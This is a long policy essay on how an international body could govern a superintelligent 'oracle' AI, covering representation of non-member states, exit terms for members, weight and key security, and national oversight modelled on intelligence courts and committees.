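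At the IMF and the World Bank, most countries share a director with others. Canada's director at the IMF also speaks for Ireland and several Caribbean states. Directors must cast all of their group's votes together, so a country that disagrees with its group can't vote separately. About 45 countries in sub-Saharan Africa shared two IMF directors until November 2024, when the IMF added a third. This cut the average from about 23 countries per director to 15, which gives directors more time for each country but gave the region no more votes. The World Bank had made the same change in 2010.

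The Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in developing countries, gives those countries 12 of its 24 board seats, although rich countries supply nearly all the money. In July 2018 the board spent much of a meeting arguing over its agenda and approved no projects, and the fund's director resigned. The following year the board adopted a rule that lets four fifths of those voting decide when consensus fails. The fund has since committed billions of dollars, so equal representation hasn't paralysed it. But the developing countries' seats gave them no way to stop the United States from cancelling $4 billion in pledges in 2025.

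The Antarctic Treaty is closer to what an oracle body would need, because it gives different rights to different countries. Any UN member can join, but only parties that do substantial research in Antarctica take part in decisions, which need consensus. In 1982 Malaysia's prime minister criticised this arrangement at the UN. The next year the deciding parties admitted India and Brazil and began inviting the other parties to meetings. By 2025, 29 of the 58 parties could take part in decisions. A research station is an expensive way to qualify, and politics affects admission too, since the deciding parties have recently failed to agree on Canada and Belarus. An oracle body could set a cheaper condition, such as accepting inspections.

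CERN lets observers attend its Council meetings and read the papers, but they can't vote. The United States has this status even though it contributed $531 million to CERN's largest accelerator and its detectors. Observer status gives outsiders information without slowing anything down, and members can take the status away. CERN suspended Russia's in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine. Observers could safely attend an oracle body's budget debates, but not its debates about secret questions.

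### Who decides which countries are in good standing

Forethought proposes giving countries "in good standing" 10% of the equity, restricted access and a promise to respect their sovereignty. To qualify, a country must not have tried to train a model using more than 10²⁷ operations without the project's permission, or engaged in "cyber attacks or other aggressive action" against members. Inspectors could check the first condition by looking at chips and electricity use. The second is much vaguer. "Aggressive action" could mean an invasion or a trade embargo, and the members would decide what counts.

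Even a technical test can become political when members apply it. In 1977 the IAEA's Board designated Egypt instead of South Africa as the most advanced nuclear state in Africa. South Africa was clearly more advanced, but most governments wanted it off the Board because of apartheid. Their cause was good, but a majority with a worse cause could use the same method.

The draft makes a country's good standing a major decision, which requires two thirds of the vote, but doesn't specify the country's status if the vote fails. If a country needs two thirds in favour to gain good standing, the United States alone could exclude any country, because the other members have only 48% of the vote between them. If a country has good standing until two thirds vote to remove it, the United States would need allies to exclude it, provided that governments held the other votes. One sentence in the charter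 could specify which rule applies.

The sovereignty promise is weaker still. Enforcing the project's agreements is also a major decision, so the United States could use its 52% to block enforcement against itself, and the draft gives non-members no court where they could challenge this. Ukraine accepted a similar bargain in 1994, when it gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory and Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. The promise might not even cover the question about copper prices, since driving a hard bargain doesn't normally violate a country's sovereignty.

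Members would have some reason to judge fairly, because if they punished a country on a pretext, other non-members would see less point in giving up frontier training. This reason would weaken as the project's lead grew and rivals became less of a threat, so members shouldn't be the only judges. Inspectors could report the facts to a court of five judges, two chosen by members, two by non-members and the fifth by the other four. A country would keep its standing until the court ruled against it. Its payments could go into a separate account during the dispute, and members should never receive the money it forfeits.

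### What developing countries have asked for

In 2024 a UN advisory body found that only seven of the UN's 193 members had joined all of seven prominent international AI initiatives, and that 118 had joined none (United Nations, *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals*, 2024). The first figure exaggerates the exclusion. Slides published by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, show that the seven countries were the members of the G7, and that one of the initiatives was the G7's own, which other countries could not have signed. The second figure doesn't have this problem, and the 118 countries included nine of the 60 leading countries in AI.

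The UN has since created two bodies open to every region, a scientific panel and a companion forum. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay and the United States against. The American delegate called both bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 2026). Eight of the panel's members come from African countries, which is about Africa's share of the world's population. The United States objected even though the panel may only assess evidence, so it would probably resist a similar allocation of seats on a body that controlled an oracle.

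The companion forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, and the forum will meet again in New York in May 2027. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that the United States took part only at working level.

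Developing countries asked for more than access. The Group of 77 (2026), an alliance of more than 130 of them that spoke jointly with China, said that the next divide would be over "the capacity to shape technology". It asked for:

- permanent programmes to build up universities, regulators and research centres;
- voluntary financing to pay for them;
- a Dialogue that leads to practical partnerships;
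- better coordination within the UN.

The South Centre, a think tank that belongs to developing countries, went further in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It asked for control over how others mine national data, mandatory technology transfer, and a substantive role in setting safety standards. Control over its data would help protect a country, because answers to many harmful questions about it would rely on that data. Neither statement included a request for a say in what other states ask their own AI systems.

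These blocs are less united than their joint statements suggest. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) points out that the Group of 77's statement never mentions human rights, while Uruguay's national statement calls for AI grounded in human rights law. Uruguay also read out the group's statement. A single representative for all developing countries would have to leave out whatever they disagreed about.

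Forethought's restricted access would fall well short of these requests. The example body reserves 100 question slots a year for 184 non-members, so each would get one about every 22 months. Countries with the same problem, such as a crop disease, could pool their slots. Many countries would also need help writing good questions and using the answers. Attending meetings costs money too, and in April 2026 the Group of 77 asked for travel support so that developing countries could take part in the Dialogue.

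### A global citizens' assembly

Governments don't always speak for their people, and some would use a seat on an oracle body mainly to protect themselves from their own citizens. In the essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang instead propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and governments.

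The essay compares the race to build AI to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag by cooperating, but each can leave to catch a hare alone. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he doubts the others will stay. Suppose that slowing down is worth 4 to a country if everyone else does too and 0 if they don't, while racing is always worth 3. The country will slow down only if it thinks the chance that the others will is above 75%. Landemore and Tang argue that countries need verification and a witness that all sides believe. Evaluators hired by the companies can't be that witness for a rival government, but an assembly might be.

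The argument depends on countries preferring a shared slowdown to winning. A witness cannot stop a country that would rather win, because that country will keep racing however much it trusts the others. The Chinese and US governments also might not believe an assembly of ordinary people about technical matters. The assembly would have to rely on experts, and the two governments might distrust them too.

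Assemblies chosen by lot have worked best when a government has arranged a next step. Ireland's assembly recommended legalising abortion in 2017, the government called a referendum, and 66% of voters agreed. The Global Assembly of 2021, which brought together 100 people chosen by lot from around the world, presented a declaration at the UN climate summit, but no government had to respond. Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late* suggests that the heads of AI companies may be better placed to run a global consultation, because they can use their products to put a question to hundreds of millions of people in a week. This would reach far more people than an assembly, but the companies would be running a consultation about themselves.

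An assembly couldn't review each question put to an oracle, since many would be secret and 1,000 a year would be too many. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly instead set limits for officials before an emergency and judge afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. An oracle body could convene 200 people chosen by lot every two years to do both, and its charter could require the board to answer each recommendation publicly within six months.

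### A design for the example body

Non-member governments could elect five representatives by secret ballot: two for Africa, two for Asia and the Pacific, and one for everyone else. Each would serve a single four-year term, and the body would pay their staff.

The representatives shouldn't see secret questions, but somebody has to check them for possible harm to non-members. British courts have a similar problem when the government wants to deport someone on the basis of secret intelligence. Since 1997, a lawyer with security clearance, called a special advocate, has been able to see the evidence and argue for that person. Advocates usually can't discuss the case with the person after seeing the secret material, so they may miss an innocent explanation. An oracle body could employ an advocate for non-members, who would have the same limitation. Countries could tell the advocate in advance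 what they most wanted to protect, although a list of every country's worries would be a target for theft.

| Decision | Non-members' power | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting a question that could seriously harm a non-member | Delay for up to 30 days, until six of the nine members approve it | The advocate, up to 20 times a year |
| Publishing an answer that exposes systems used in non-member countries | Delay for 14 days | The advocate |
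| Admitting a question that asks how to attack or coerce a non-member | Block | The court, at the advocate's request |
| Changing non-members' slots, payments or rules on standing | Block | Three of the five representatives |
| Releasing the model weights | Block | Four of the five representatives |
| Budget, staff and choice of developer | Comment | Any representative |
| Private questions about a member's own weaknesses | Comment on yearly totals only | Any representative |

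The board would vote on at most 20 questions a year beyond the 90 that members can already send it. In an emergency such as an epidemic, six of the nine members could end a delay at once, and the advocate would report on the case afterwards. The blocks cover decisions that are hard to reverse or where members would obviously benefit from a wrong decision. Members might object most to the block on releasing the weights, but all nine must already agree to a release, so it will seldom be urgent.

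The ban on questions about coercion should also protect countries that have lost their good standing, because those are the countries members have the strongest motive to coerce. Members may sometimes need to know whether such a country is preparing an attack. The charter could let them ask where the country's missiles are, but not how to cut off its food supply.

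## Preparing for a member to leave

A member might leave an oracle body because it lost an important vote, elected a new government, or learned enough to build its own system. The body can stop a former member from asking more questions, but it can't take back most of what the member has already learned.

| What a member could take | Can the charter recover it? | How long it would matter |
|---|---|---|
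| A usable copy of the weights | No, because nobody can prove that every copy is gone | Possibly for ever |
| Its part of the divided key | Yes, the other members can make it useless | Until they replace their own parts |
| Engineers who worked on the system | Only those who choose to stay | Years |
| Methods for building and running it | No | Probably a year or two |
| Past answers | No | Weeks for a software flaw, years for a drug, indefinitely for a weapon |
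| Knowledge of what others asked | No | Until the askers fix their weaknesses or change their plans |

The divided key is the easiest to deal with. Under the scheme described earlier, each of nine founders holds one point on a curve, and any six points reveal the key. If one founder leaves, the other eight can switch to a new curve that hides the same key and give themselves new points on it, which don't work with the leaver's old point. At least four of the eight must also destroy their old points. Otherwise, the leaver could still find five partners with old points and unlock any copy of the encrypted weights it had kept.

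### North Korea's two notices

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member must give three months' notice, with reasons, to the other members and the UN Security Council.

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not accept inspections until 1992. Inspectors concluded that it had probably separated more plutonium than it had reported, and asked to see other sites. In 1993 it gave notice that it would leave, then suspended the notice one day before it was due to take effect. At the end of 2002 it expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had served 89 days of its notice ten years earlier.

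Governments never settled whether North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty was valid. The head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, said that a withdrawal could take effect only after three months, according to remarks collected by the Acronym Institute. After three months, Japan still considered North Korea bound by the treaty because it had not followed the withdrawal procedure (VOA's *Waiting Period Ends on North Korean Nuclear Treaty Withdraw* (2003)). Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, points out that the notice clause reads as a promise rather than a condition, so a state that broke it might owe compensation but still be out of the treaty. The International Peace Institute (2010) still listed North Korea's status as an open issue seven years later, after the country had tested two nuclear weapons.

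There was also no agreement on who could judge a member's reasons for leaving. Kirgis reads Article X as leaving that decision to the departing state. By contrast, Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), who helped to negotiate the treaty, argue in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* that the drafters required notice to the Security Council so that it could act if a departure threatened peace. But China would not support an order to North Korea in 1993 and would probably have vetoed one in 2003.

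Leaving the treaty also ended North Korea's inspection agreement, which applied only while the country was a member. In 2005 the European Union proposed that equipment a state had acquired for peaceful purposes should stay under inspection after the state left. The state would have to freeze any of it that came from abroad, then dismantle or return it. Japan wanted suppliers to secure the right to demand such equipment back. The treaty's review conference that year agreed on nothing of substance. More recently, Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported in November that Iranian politicians were discussing withdrawal.

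North Korea is a weaker example of a member profiting from membership than people often assume. Bunn and Timerbaev say it received some help because it belonged to the treaty, but Soviet training began in the 1950s and its Soviet research reactor dates from the 1960s. It based its plutonium-producing reactor on a British design that was already public. The case is better evidence of what happens when exit rules are vague. An oracle body's charter should require a member that cancels its notice to restart the full notice period if it later decides to leave. It should also name a court to decide whether a departure is valid, and keep the duties attached to anything a member received in force after it leaves.

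### A leak that needed no withdrawal

The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan got his knowledge of uranium enrichment from a consortium that his country had never joined. In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to enrich uranium together, which led to the company URENCO. Khan started working for a Dutch contractor to the project in 1972. In 1974 he spent about two weeks at the enrichment plant in Almelo translating German documents about an advanced centrifuge. He returned to Pakistan in December 1975 with designs and a list of firms that made the parts.

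Pakistan could probably build a bomb by the mid-1980s and tested several in 1998. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons.

Exit rules would not have helped here, because no member left. An oracle body faces the same risk from contractors and from members that prepare a breakout while still attending meetings. Pakistan needed about ten years because it had to build factories and make thousands of precise machines. Someone who stole an oracle's weights and already had enough chips might need only days. The body should therefore apply its security rules to contractors' staff as strictly as to its own, and shouldn't give anyone complete designs to translate.

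### When the leaver loses access

Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, has an open signal for everyone and an encrypted one for governments, which is harder to jam or fake. Britain had paid about £1.2 billion towards Galileo, and a British company had built navigation equipment for many of the satellites. After Britain voted to leave the EU, the EU offered to negotiate over use of the encrypted signal but would not let an outside country help to build or oversee its most secure parts. Britain decided not to let its armed forces depend on a system it couldn't inspect, and its access ended with the Brexit transition period in December 2020. It had considered building its own system for an estimated £3–5 billion but dropped the plan that September.

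Britain kept its engineers and their skills but lost the signal, because the signal is a service that needs current keys. An oracle that members can only query works the same way. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer can withdraw access to a closed model but can't recall weights it has released. But the EU had to move a backup security centre from England to Spain, so even a member that isn't the main host may have equipment on its territory that the body must replace when that member leaves.

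CERN took longer to break with Russia. It suspended Russia's observer status two weeks after the February 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but their cooperation agreement ran for five-year terms and renewed automatically unless one side gave six months' notice. In December 2023 CERN's Council decided to let the agreements with Russia and Belarus expire. The agreement with Belarus ended on 27 June 2024 and the one with Russia on 30 November (CERN (2023)). The decision affected about 500 scientists linked to Russian institutes, according to Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties* (2024).

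The break was also incomplete, because CERN kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international laboratory near Moscow. Restrictions from 2022 still apply, according to CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR*. The 33 months between the invasion and the end of cooperation did little harm at a laboratory that publishes its results. But in the example body, a member with the usual 43 question slots a year could ask 118 questions in that time. The body's charter should let six of the nine members suspend a member's access within days, well before they decide whether to expel it.

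### When the largest member leaves

The United States gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave the World Health Organization, and it formally left on 22 January 2026. The notice year gave WHO little protection. During that year the US government stopped its funding and withdrew all its staff, according to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). When the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on a year's notice if the country had met its financial obligations for the current year. But the government left without paying its dues for 2024 and 2025, which totaled $260 million according to Fierce Healthcare's *US to officially exit WHO despite unpaid fees totaling $260M*. Two days after the exit, WHO said only that the notification "raises issues" for its governing bodies to consider (WHO, 2026).

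Clinical Trials Arena's *US set to officially exit WHO in culmination of Trump's domestic push* estimates that the United States had supplied 12–15% of WHO's budget. WHO planned to cut a quarter of its workforce, according to domain-b's *US Formally Exits World Health Organization*. The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) reports that China became the largest payer of compulsory dues, but its voluntary donations stayed low in 2025. Still, WHO kept its headquarters, its data and most of its members. An oracle body could lose much more if its largest member were also its host.

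If a small member leaves the example body, it loses 43 slots a year and the other members are barely affected. If the host leaves and keeps the only machines, the other eight members lose all 344 of their slots. If half the capacity were at an independent second site, they would still have 500 slots. After setting aside a tenth of these for non-members and a tenth as a reserve, they would have 50 each, more than before, because the host had been using over half of the members' slots.

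Money would be a smaller problem. If the host had paid 52% of the costs and the body held a reserve worth two years' spending, the reserve could cover the host's share for almost four years (2 / 0.52). The other members would worry most that the host had become a rival with the same system and perhaps more chips.

A host that stays can also gain power when small members leave. If the eight other members hold 6% of the votes each and three of them leave, the host's share rises from 52% to 63% (52 / 82). If a fourth leaves, it rises to 68%, and the host can pass a two-thirds vote alone. A host that wanted control could therefore make membership unpleasant for its most stubborn partners so that they leave. Drafters can prevent this by keeping a departed member's votes in the total until a new member takes them up. Counting members as well as votes would also help, since the host would still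 need the support of three of the four other members that remain.

### How long retained knowledge would matter

Some current evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers have to catch up with the leading closed models from outside, much as a former member without the weights would have to catch up with the oracle. Estimates of how far behind they are depend on the test:

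- On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on a broad index, and the best American one was 177 days behind (Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*).
- On cybersecurity, the gap was six to seven months in October (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*). AISI had measured four to seven months in July.
- *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones.

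The figures for private questions are probably the best guide to real ability, because developers can train a model for a public test, deliberately or not. They may be somewhat too high, since testers often run open models through outside companies whose faulty set-ups can lower those models' scores.

A capable outsider therefore seems to be about three to ten months behind. A former member that knew the methods and had enough chips could probably do at least as well. But these figures measure how long ago the leading models first reached the level open models have now, which may differ from how long open models will need to match today's best. Raschka's figure also changes daily. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November, and the gap then grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared.

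Outsiders catch up partly by hiring people, working out rivals' methods and training their models on rivals' answers, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Knowing that something is possible also helps. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But Epoch AI doubts that these methods can make up for having only a tenth of a rival's computing power.

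A superintelligent oracle might be much harder to catch up with. Epoch AI estimates that about four billion tokens (short pieces of text) from a reasoning model are enough to train another model to much of its ability. If the example body gave 1,000 answers a year of 10,000 tokens each, a member that kept every answer would collect ten million tokens a year and need 400 years to reach four billion. Restricting members to reviewed questions would therefore almost prevent them from catching up by training on the oracle's answers, the method that helps outsiders most today.

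The oracle could also speed up research on its successor. If it made progress ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. The published figures exclude any stronger systems that companies keep to themselves, so the true gap may already be wider.

A departing host might catch up faster than makers of open models do, because it would have engineers, methods and many chips that they lack. A single answer explaining how to build a stronger AI could also help it more than billions of ordinary tokens, which is another reason to block such questions. For planning, drafters could assume that stolen methods stay useful for one or two years and that a stolen copy of the weights is a permanent loss, because its holder could use it to build better versions.

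### Terms of departure

A notice period gives the other members time to replace the departing member's money, staff and equipment, but it also gives that member time to collect answers. The charter could require one year's notice and suspend the member's right to ask private questions on the day it gives notice. During that year the member would keep paying and could still ask questions whose answers the body would publish.

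If a member is suspended when it gives notice, one that plans to leave will ask its questions before giving notice. Under the original rules, the host could use all 456 of its slots in a few weeks and then resign. A monthly limit of one twelfth of a member's slots would hold the host to 38, with extra questions allowed in an emergency if six members agreed.

After leaving, a member should still keep secret answers secret, respect the bans on military use and coercion, and let inspectors visit data centres that use the body's methods. The remaining members can't force a powerful state to do any of this, but they can agree in advance on a joint response, such as cutting off chip sales, so that the leaver can't bargain with the eight governments one at a time. They should also receive a list of their own questions that the leaver's officials had seen, so that they can repair the weaknesses those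 questions revealed.

Engineers from the departing country are free to go home, and their government may order them to. The body could offer them permanent jobs and residence in another member country, which would keep some of their knowledge within the body. If they don't accept, it should end their access during the notice year.

A deposit held outside the member's territory makes leaving more expensive. By the earlier test, the host does better to behave as long as its gain G is smaller than B × T, the total value of the others' cooperation. If it would also forfeit a deposit D, the test becomes

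G < B × T + D.

In the earlier example, the host gained 5 units and lost only 2 units of cooperation, so the deposit would have to be worth more than 3 units, or three years of cooperation. When the gain is in the trillions, no government would willingly deposit that much, so deposits will mostly deter ordinary quarrels. Forfeited money should go to the fund for non-members so that the remaining members don't profit from driving someone out.

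Giving members answers but never a usable copy of the weights is more effective than any of these penalties, because it doesn't depend on the leaver's cooperation. But it can't work against a departing host that keeps the machines, so the host's exit terms should include a longer notice period, perhaps two years, and an immediate transfer of the key and the newest version of the system to the second site. If the host refuses, its departure becomes a seizure of the site, and the body has to rely on its locks.

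### Would strict terms keep states from joining?

A charter that did not let members leave would probably have few of them, because governments care a great deal about being able to withdraw. Bunn and Timerbaev recall that when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, American negotiators needed a right to withdraw to win the Senate's consent. Some senators might have wanted to resume tests if China began its own. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, also held that any country could abandon obligations that had come to threaten its supreme interests.

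But strict terms also protect each member from the others' departures. Suppose that each of the nine members has a 10% chance of leaving, and that strict terms make a leaver lose 10 units but spare every remaining member a loss of 2 units per departure. A state considering membership would expect to lose 1 unit under the terms. It can expect 0.8 departures among the other eight, so the protection is worth about 1.6 units and it should accept. A state with a 20% chance of leaving would expect to lose 2 units and should refuse. Strict terms would therefore tend to keep out the states most likely to leave, which is useful unless one of them is the state that has the chips.

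The exit terms could also depend on what a member has received. A state that had read hundreds of private answers would forfeit much more than one that had asked only about crop diseases. New members would then forfeit little if they left early, which might reassure a nervous parliament.

Members may also have a good reason to leave. If the host captured the body, strict exit terms would trap the smaller members and take away their threat to leave, one of the few threats they have. The charter should let a member leave at once with its whole deposit if the court finds that the body has seriously broken its own rules. If at least six members, the number needed to unlock the weights, leave together on these grounds, they should also be able to take the second site and its copy of the system with them. The host would then have more to lose from capturing the body.

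## Overseeing a system held by one state

If governments never agree on a charter, or a host state withdraws and keeps the machines, one state will hold the oracle alone. Its legislature might put a national committee in charge of the questions put to the oracle. The closest precedents are the committees and courts that supervise spying, which also have to judge secret requests. The government would be the most powerful party in a national system, because it would run the oracle, employ the people who understand it, and usually choose the people who oversee it.

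### How three countries supervise their spies

The American system grew out of the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry that began in 1975 under Frank Church. It found that the CIA had opened nearly a quarter of a million letters over 20 years. Congress responded by creating a permanent intelligence committee in each chamber and, in 1978, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court.

The two committees approve budgets, question officials in closed hearings and receive reports that the law requires. The court decides in advance whether agencies may spy on particular people inside the United States. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) and a report to Congress from the Department of Justice (2026) describe the steps:

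1. With the Attorney General's approval, an official sends the court a draft application at least seven days before seeking a decision. It describes the target, the evidence and how the agency will protect Americans' data.
2. A judge, who normally hears only the government's side, decides whether the target is probably a foreign power or its agent.
3. If the judge has doubts, the government can revise the application or withdraw it.
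4. The government can appeal against a refusal to a higher court.

In 2025 the court changed or refused 39% of draft surveillance applications, including those for physical searches. According to the Department of Justice, it granted 157 of the 257 drafts as proposed, modified 82, refused 15 in part and refused three completely. The court looks like a rubber stamp if only final applications are counted, because it approved all 250 of those for electronic surveillance and changed only eight. A committee overseeing an oracle should publish both counts, although neither shows whether the decisions were right.

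In Britain, a minister signs a warrant, and a senior judge called a judicial commissioner must approve it before it takes effect. In an emergency, the agency can start at once, and the judge reviews the warrant within three working days. Commissioners refuse fewer than 1% of warrants in a typical year. Their inspectors also visit the agencies, and a separate tribunal hears complaints. The prime minister nominates the nine members of Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee. Ministers can withhold information from the committee, and the prime minister can delay its reports. Its report on Russian interference, for example, came out in July 2020, nine months after the committee sent it to the prime minister.

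Germany has supervised its foreign intelligence service, the BND, more strictly since 2022. When the head of the service orders a surveillance programme, a panel of six former federal judges must confirm that it is lawful before it starts. A parliamentary panel elects the judges for a single 12-year term, so they can't win reappointment by pleasing the government. A separate group of staff later checks how the BND uses the data it collects.

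### Approving a question or approving a programme

Congress added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008. Under it, a US court approved general surveillance procedures for up to a year at a time. Agencies then chose the targets themselves, provided that these were foreigners abroad, and judges didn't review each one. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that coordinates US intelligence, estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, 20% more than in 2024.

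Overseers could review each question put to an oracle only if there were few enough of them. If judges spent four hours on each of 1,000 questions a year, three full-time judges could do the work. If the government bought enough chips to ask a million questions a day, judges could approve only broad categories, and officials would choose the individual questions. A legal limit on the number of questions would therefore protect oversight and save money.

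Section 702 also shows that overseers can change an agency's behaviour. In 2022 the court found that the FBI had improperly searched the collected data more than 278,000 times in 2020 and early 2021, including searches about donors to a congressional campaign. By then the FBI had changed its software so that ordinary searches left out this data unless an agent chose to include it. It also tightened its approval rules. Its searches for Americans' data fell from about 3 million in 2021 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The new default setting probably did more than another written warning would have, though the drop in searches doesn't prove that the remaining ones were proper.

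### What overseers learned too late

| Activity | Who learned late | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies copied international telegrams from 1945 | Congress, in 1975 | 30 years |
| The CIA used brutal interrogation methods from 2002 | The full Senate intelligence committee, in 2006 | 4 years |
| The US National Security Agency (NSA) broke the court's rules on phone records from 2006 | The surveillance court, in 2009 | Nearly 3 years |
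| MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, stored intercepted data unlawfully from 2014 | The judicial commissioners, in 2019 | More than 4 years |
| BND staff found in 2013 that the NSA had given them search terms aimed at European targets | The German chancellor's office, in 2015 | About 2 years |

These cases can't show the average delay, because overseers may have caught other problems early and missed some completely. But one cause in every case was that the overseers depended on the agency for facts. In the phone records case, the NSA had told the court that every number on a daily watch list met the court's standard of suspicion, but only 1,935 of 17,835 did.

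The court has the same difficulty with individual applications. In 2020 the Justice Department's inspector general examined 25 FBI applications and found apparent errors or unsupported facts in all of them, an average of about 20 in each. The department later judged almost all of these minor, but the judges had no practical way to find them.

Overseers who know the facts may be unable to share them. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked the head of US intelligence, James Clapper, in public whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper replied, "Not wittingly." Wyden knew this was wrong but could not legally say so. Three months later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists documents showing that the agency had been collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The surveillance court had approved the collection since 2006. An appeals court, which heard from both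 sides, ruled in 2015 that the law had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended it that year.

An agency can also interfere with an investigation. Senate staff investigating the CIA's interrogation programme had to read the agency's documents on computers it supplied, in a building it controlled. In January 2014, CIA employees searched the staff's files to find out how they had obtained an internal CIA review. The CIA's inspector general confirmed that five employees had acted improperly, and the agency's director apologised, but a review board he appointed then recommended no punishment. If an oracle's operator hosted the oversight committee's computers, the operator could learn what the committee suspected.

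Governments can weaken oversight without hiding anything. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency, had read the secret files on the phone records programme and found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed three of the board's members, leaving one. The law creating the board had not changed, but without the three members needed for a quorum, the board could no longer open investigations or issue official reports. A judge ruled that two of the dismissals were unlawful, but an appeals court let them stand.

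### When a surveillance law expired

Congress gave Section 702 an expiry date so that agencies would have to justify it regularly. It lapsed for the first time on 12 June 2026, as EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) had predicted the day before. Democratic support had collapsed after Trump chose a loyalist, Bill Pulte, as temporary head of the intelligence office.

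The surveillance continued anyway, because the court had approved another year of it in March and the law kept existing approvals in force. That approval ends on 17 March 2027, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. After that, the government would generally need a court order for each target. In June, two Senate committee chairs had suggested that the administration draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary, according to the Congressional Research Service.

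In November, leading Democrats on the intelligence committees were trying to renew the law before the new Congress met in January, possibly through the annual defence bill (Baratta 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Wyden and others wanted reforms first, including a warrant requirement.

The expiry date gave critics bargaining power. But the government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on Section 702 (Michigan Public, 2026), and few politicians want to be blamed for losing it. They would find it even harder to switch off an oracle. An expiry date in an oracle law should therefore apply to the machine's digital keys as well as to the legal authority, so that the system stops unless the legislature acts.

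### How the US government decides whether to reveal software flaws

The nearest thing to a committee that rules on an oracle's secret answers already meets in Washington. US agencies find flaws in software that they could either use for spying or report to the maker. Under rules that the White House published in 2017, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, they decide as follows:

1. The agency that finds a flaw reports it to an office at the NSA and recommends disclosing it or keeping it.
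2. Other agencies have five working days to say whether the flaw affects them and whether they agree.
3. If they can't agree, a board of ten departments and agencies, including Commerce and the Treasury as well as the CIA, tries to reach consensus. Otherwise it votes by majority, and a losing agency can appeal to the White House.
4. The government normally tells the software's maker within seven working days of a decision to disclose. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reconsiders each year.

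In 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws, ten of which it had kept secret in earlier years. This suggests the yearly review has some effect. But the government doesn't publish how many flaws it keeps, so outsiders can't calculate the share it discloses. In 2015 the NSA said it disclosed 91% of the flaws it reviewed, but it didn't reveal how long it had used them first.

How long a state waits to disclose a flaw can matter more than the percentage of flaws it discloses. The NSA reportedly used one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years, and told Microsoft only after someone had stolen the tool that exploited it. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017. Two months later, criminals or spies linked to North Korea used the stolen tool in the WannaCry attack, which hit computers in about 150 countries and led British hospitals, whose patients had no representative on the board, to cancel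 about 19,000 appointments.

The process also has exceptions. In 2016 the FBI paid for a way into a dead terrorist's iPhone but did not buy the technical details, so it had no flaw to submit. An oracle's operator could use a similar gap by having a contractor ask the question.

An oracle committee could copy the mixed membership and the yearly review, but it should drop the exceptions and publish how many answers it withholds. It should also run its own office, since the NSA receives the reports on flaws that it may want to keep secret. Otherwise, a shared body's rules for publishing answers would need few changes.

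### Overseers who understand less than the system

Overseers of intelligence agencies lack facts, but they can usually understand the facts they get. A committee overseeing a superintelligence might have every document and still not understand an answer. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that political theory assumes governors and governed have roughly similar minds. Rost considers a superintelligent system with binding authority over a limited field and assesses it for legitimacy, accountability, correction, freedom from domination, limits on scope, and resilience.

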